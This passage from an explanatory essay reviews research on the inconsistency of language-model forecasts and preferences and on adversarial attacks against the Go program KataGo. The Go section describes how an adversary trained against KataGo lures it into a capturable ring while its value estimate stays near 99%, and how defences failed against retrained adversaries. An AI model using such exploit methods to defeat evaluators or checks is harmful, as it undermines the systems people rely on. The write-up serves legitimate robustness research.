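Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to the person who accepts them.) They asked fourteen questions about the next day's return on a share, each covering a different range and asked in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar of stakes, counting a ticket that pays $1 as a stake of $1.

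In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 81.67% that it would fall between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 78.33%. If each ticket pays $1, a trader who buys tickets on both narrow ranges and sells one on the wide range makes 3.3 cents whatever the share does, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three tickets. Each forecast also has to move by 1.1 percentage points to make the three consistent, with the narrow ones going up and the wide one coming down.

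The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the more consistent models again tended to be more accurate.

The consistency of the forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were asked. An irrelevant remark could increase GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency about tenfold. One of the most damaging was a user's claim to know little about forecasting but have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Adding questions that linked two shares, or several days, also made the forecasts less consistent. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same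 every time.

This may help to explain a more favourable result in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where most models did very well on two measures of consistency. Those measures compare different possible outcomes of a single event, whereas Paleka and colleagues combine answers to separate questions. A model that is shown all the outcomes at once can more easily give them consistent probabilities.

Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade on these forecasts, so their profits measure inconsistency rather than actual earnings. Their bets also all take place at the same time. Other researchers study how a model's beliefs change. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. If a model that begins with a high probability usually raises it further, it should have started higher. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty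 in biochemical domains* (2026) applies such a test to agents that choose a series of experiments, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale condition to a model's predictions as it generates a series of answers.

Andrews, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that language models violated a condition of this kind, and the researchers reduced the violations with further training. But a trader would need side bets, like those against the hopeful farmer, to turn a predictable change in belief into a guaranteed profit.

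### Go programs that thought they were winning

The clearest defeats of a trained evaluator come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches ahead using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could predict KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network on any position, but in the game itself it could only make ordinary moves. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

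KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary while using enough search to be much stronger than the best human players. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. One member of the team, an expert player, learned this method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

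For most of a typical game against the adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then suddenly switched to a probable loss, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate can stay high for many moves after its position has become hopeless.

A Bellman check on most of these moves would find very little. If KataGo rates its chances at 99% both before and after a move, the two ratings agree, even if it has already lost. The error shows up only in the last few moves, when the estimate collapses. In this respect KataGo resembles the player of the number game whose table passed every check except the comparison with the final scores. (In some games its estimates did swing wildly before they settled on a loss, and a check would catch those.)

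KataGo learns to estimate its chance of winning from games against itself. If neither copy can capture the ring, an estimate of 99% could be right for those games and badly wrong against an opponent who can. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also think self-play training is a likely cause of the weakness.

These defeats aren't money pumps, because the adversary wins a contest in which one side has to lose, and it never trades at KataGo's prices. Someone who could bet against KataGo at its own odds would do very well, paying about one cent for a ticket worth a dollar if the adversary won. But the adversary's moves decide whether the ticket pays, so this bettor would be in the same position as the trader who sold contracts on barley that he controlled. The defeats do resemble money pumps in one way, since a copy of KataGo that doesn't learn between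 games can lose in the same way repeatedly.

### Defences that hold until the next attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions in which an attack was under way. This worked well against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that version, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

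Tseng and colleagues then tested this defence and two others.

| Defence | Result against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | A May 2024 version of KataGo lost 56% of games while searching 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | KataGo lost 81% of games while searching 512 positions per move |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | The ring attack still worked |

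The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Human players easily see how to answer these, but the programs' training against one variation didn't carry over well to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a quite different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

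A search found no tests of these defences from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't clear how well current versions of KataGo would resist attack. *Beyond Accuracy*, from December 2025, still uses the attacks on KataGo as an example of how a strong program can fail. The published evidence does show that beating every known adversary is a poor guide to how a program will do against a new one.

### What language models prefer

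Other studies test what language models choose, which is closer to what a money pump exploits. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Every model was averse to risk, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. Someone trying the dean's trick of leading them round a cycle of contracts would therefore have found few cycles to exploit in this task.

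But moving an option to a different place on the menu, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how much a model valued it. Buchanan and Foster found that these changes affected the strength of preferences more than their order, and could change a choice only when two options were nearly equal. A trader who controlled the menu might get a model to swap two such options back and forth, but couldn't charge much for each swap.

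The earlier study *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices between gambles. The models' choices were also mostly transitive, and only the versions trained for conversation violated transitivity.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. They summarised these choices with a single number, k, from the discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + kt). It was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models. With t in days, a person would give a reward 100 days away about 43% of its full weight, and the models would give it at least 67%.

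The models were therefore more patient than people, but this doesn't show that they were dynamically consistent. A chooser with a small k still changes her mind in some cases, though fewer, and it is still unknown whether this discount function fits language models at all. To find out whether a model reverses its choices, one would have to offer it the same two payments at different lengths of time before they are due, as the merchant did with the farmer.

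Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When the model needed the money within one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the late payment about half the time, largely because of the order in which the options appeared. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A model that fails this test has misjudged which option meets its goal, so the failure is weak evidence about whether its preferences change over time.

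### Actual losing trades

None of these studies had a trader make a series of offers to a trained evaluator and collect money from it. The closest work concerns language models. Andrews writes that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed Dutch books from models' inconsistent probabilities and money pumps from their cyclic preferences. He doesn't say whether the models accepted the trades.

That detail matters because answering separate questions is different from trading. A model that contradicts itself across fourteen separate sessions may stop doing so when the offers arrive in one conversation, just as GPT-OSS-120B became almost fully consistent when given all the questions together. A trader could avoid this by using a fresh session for each trade, but the same person or company would then have to pay for all the trades.

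A model may also refuse bets that its own stated probabilities make attractive. Andrews cites work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that these didn't fully explain the models' choices. If a model doesn't act on the probabilities it gives, a bettor may be unable to make the profit calculated from them.
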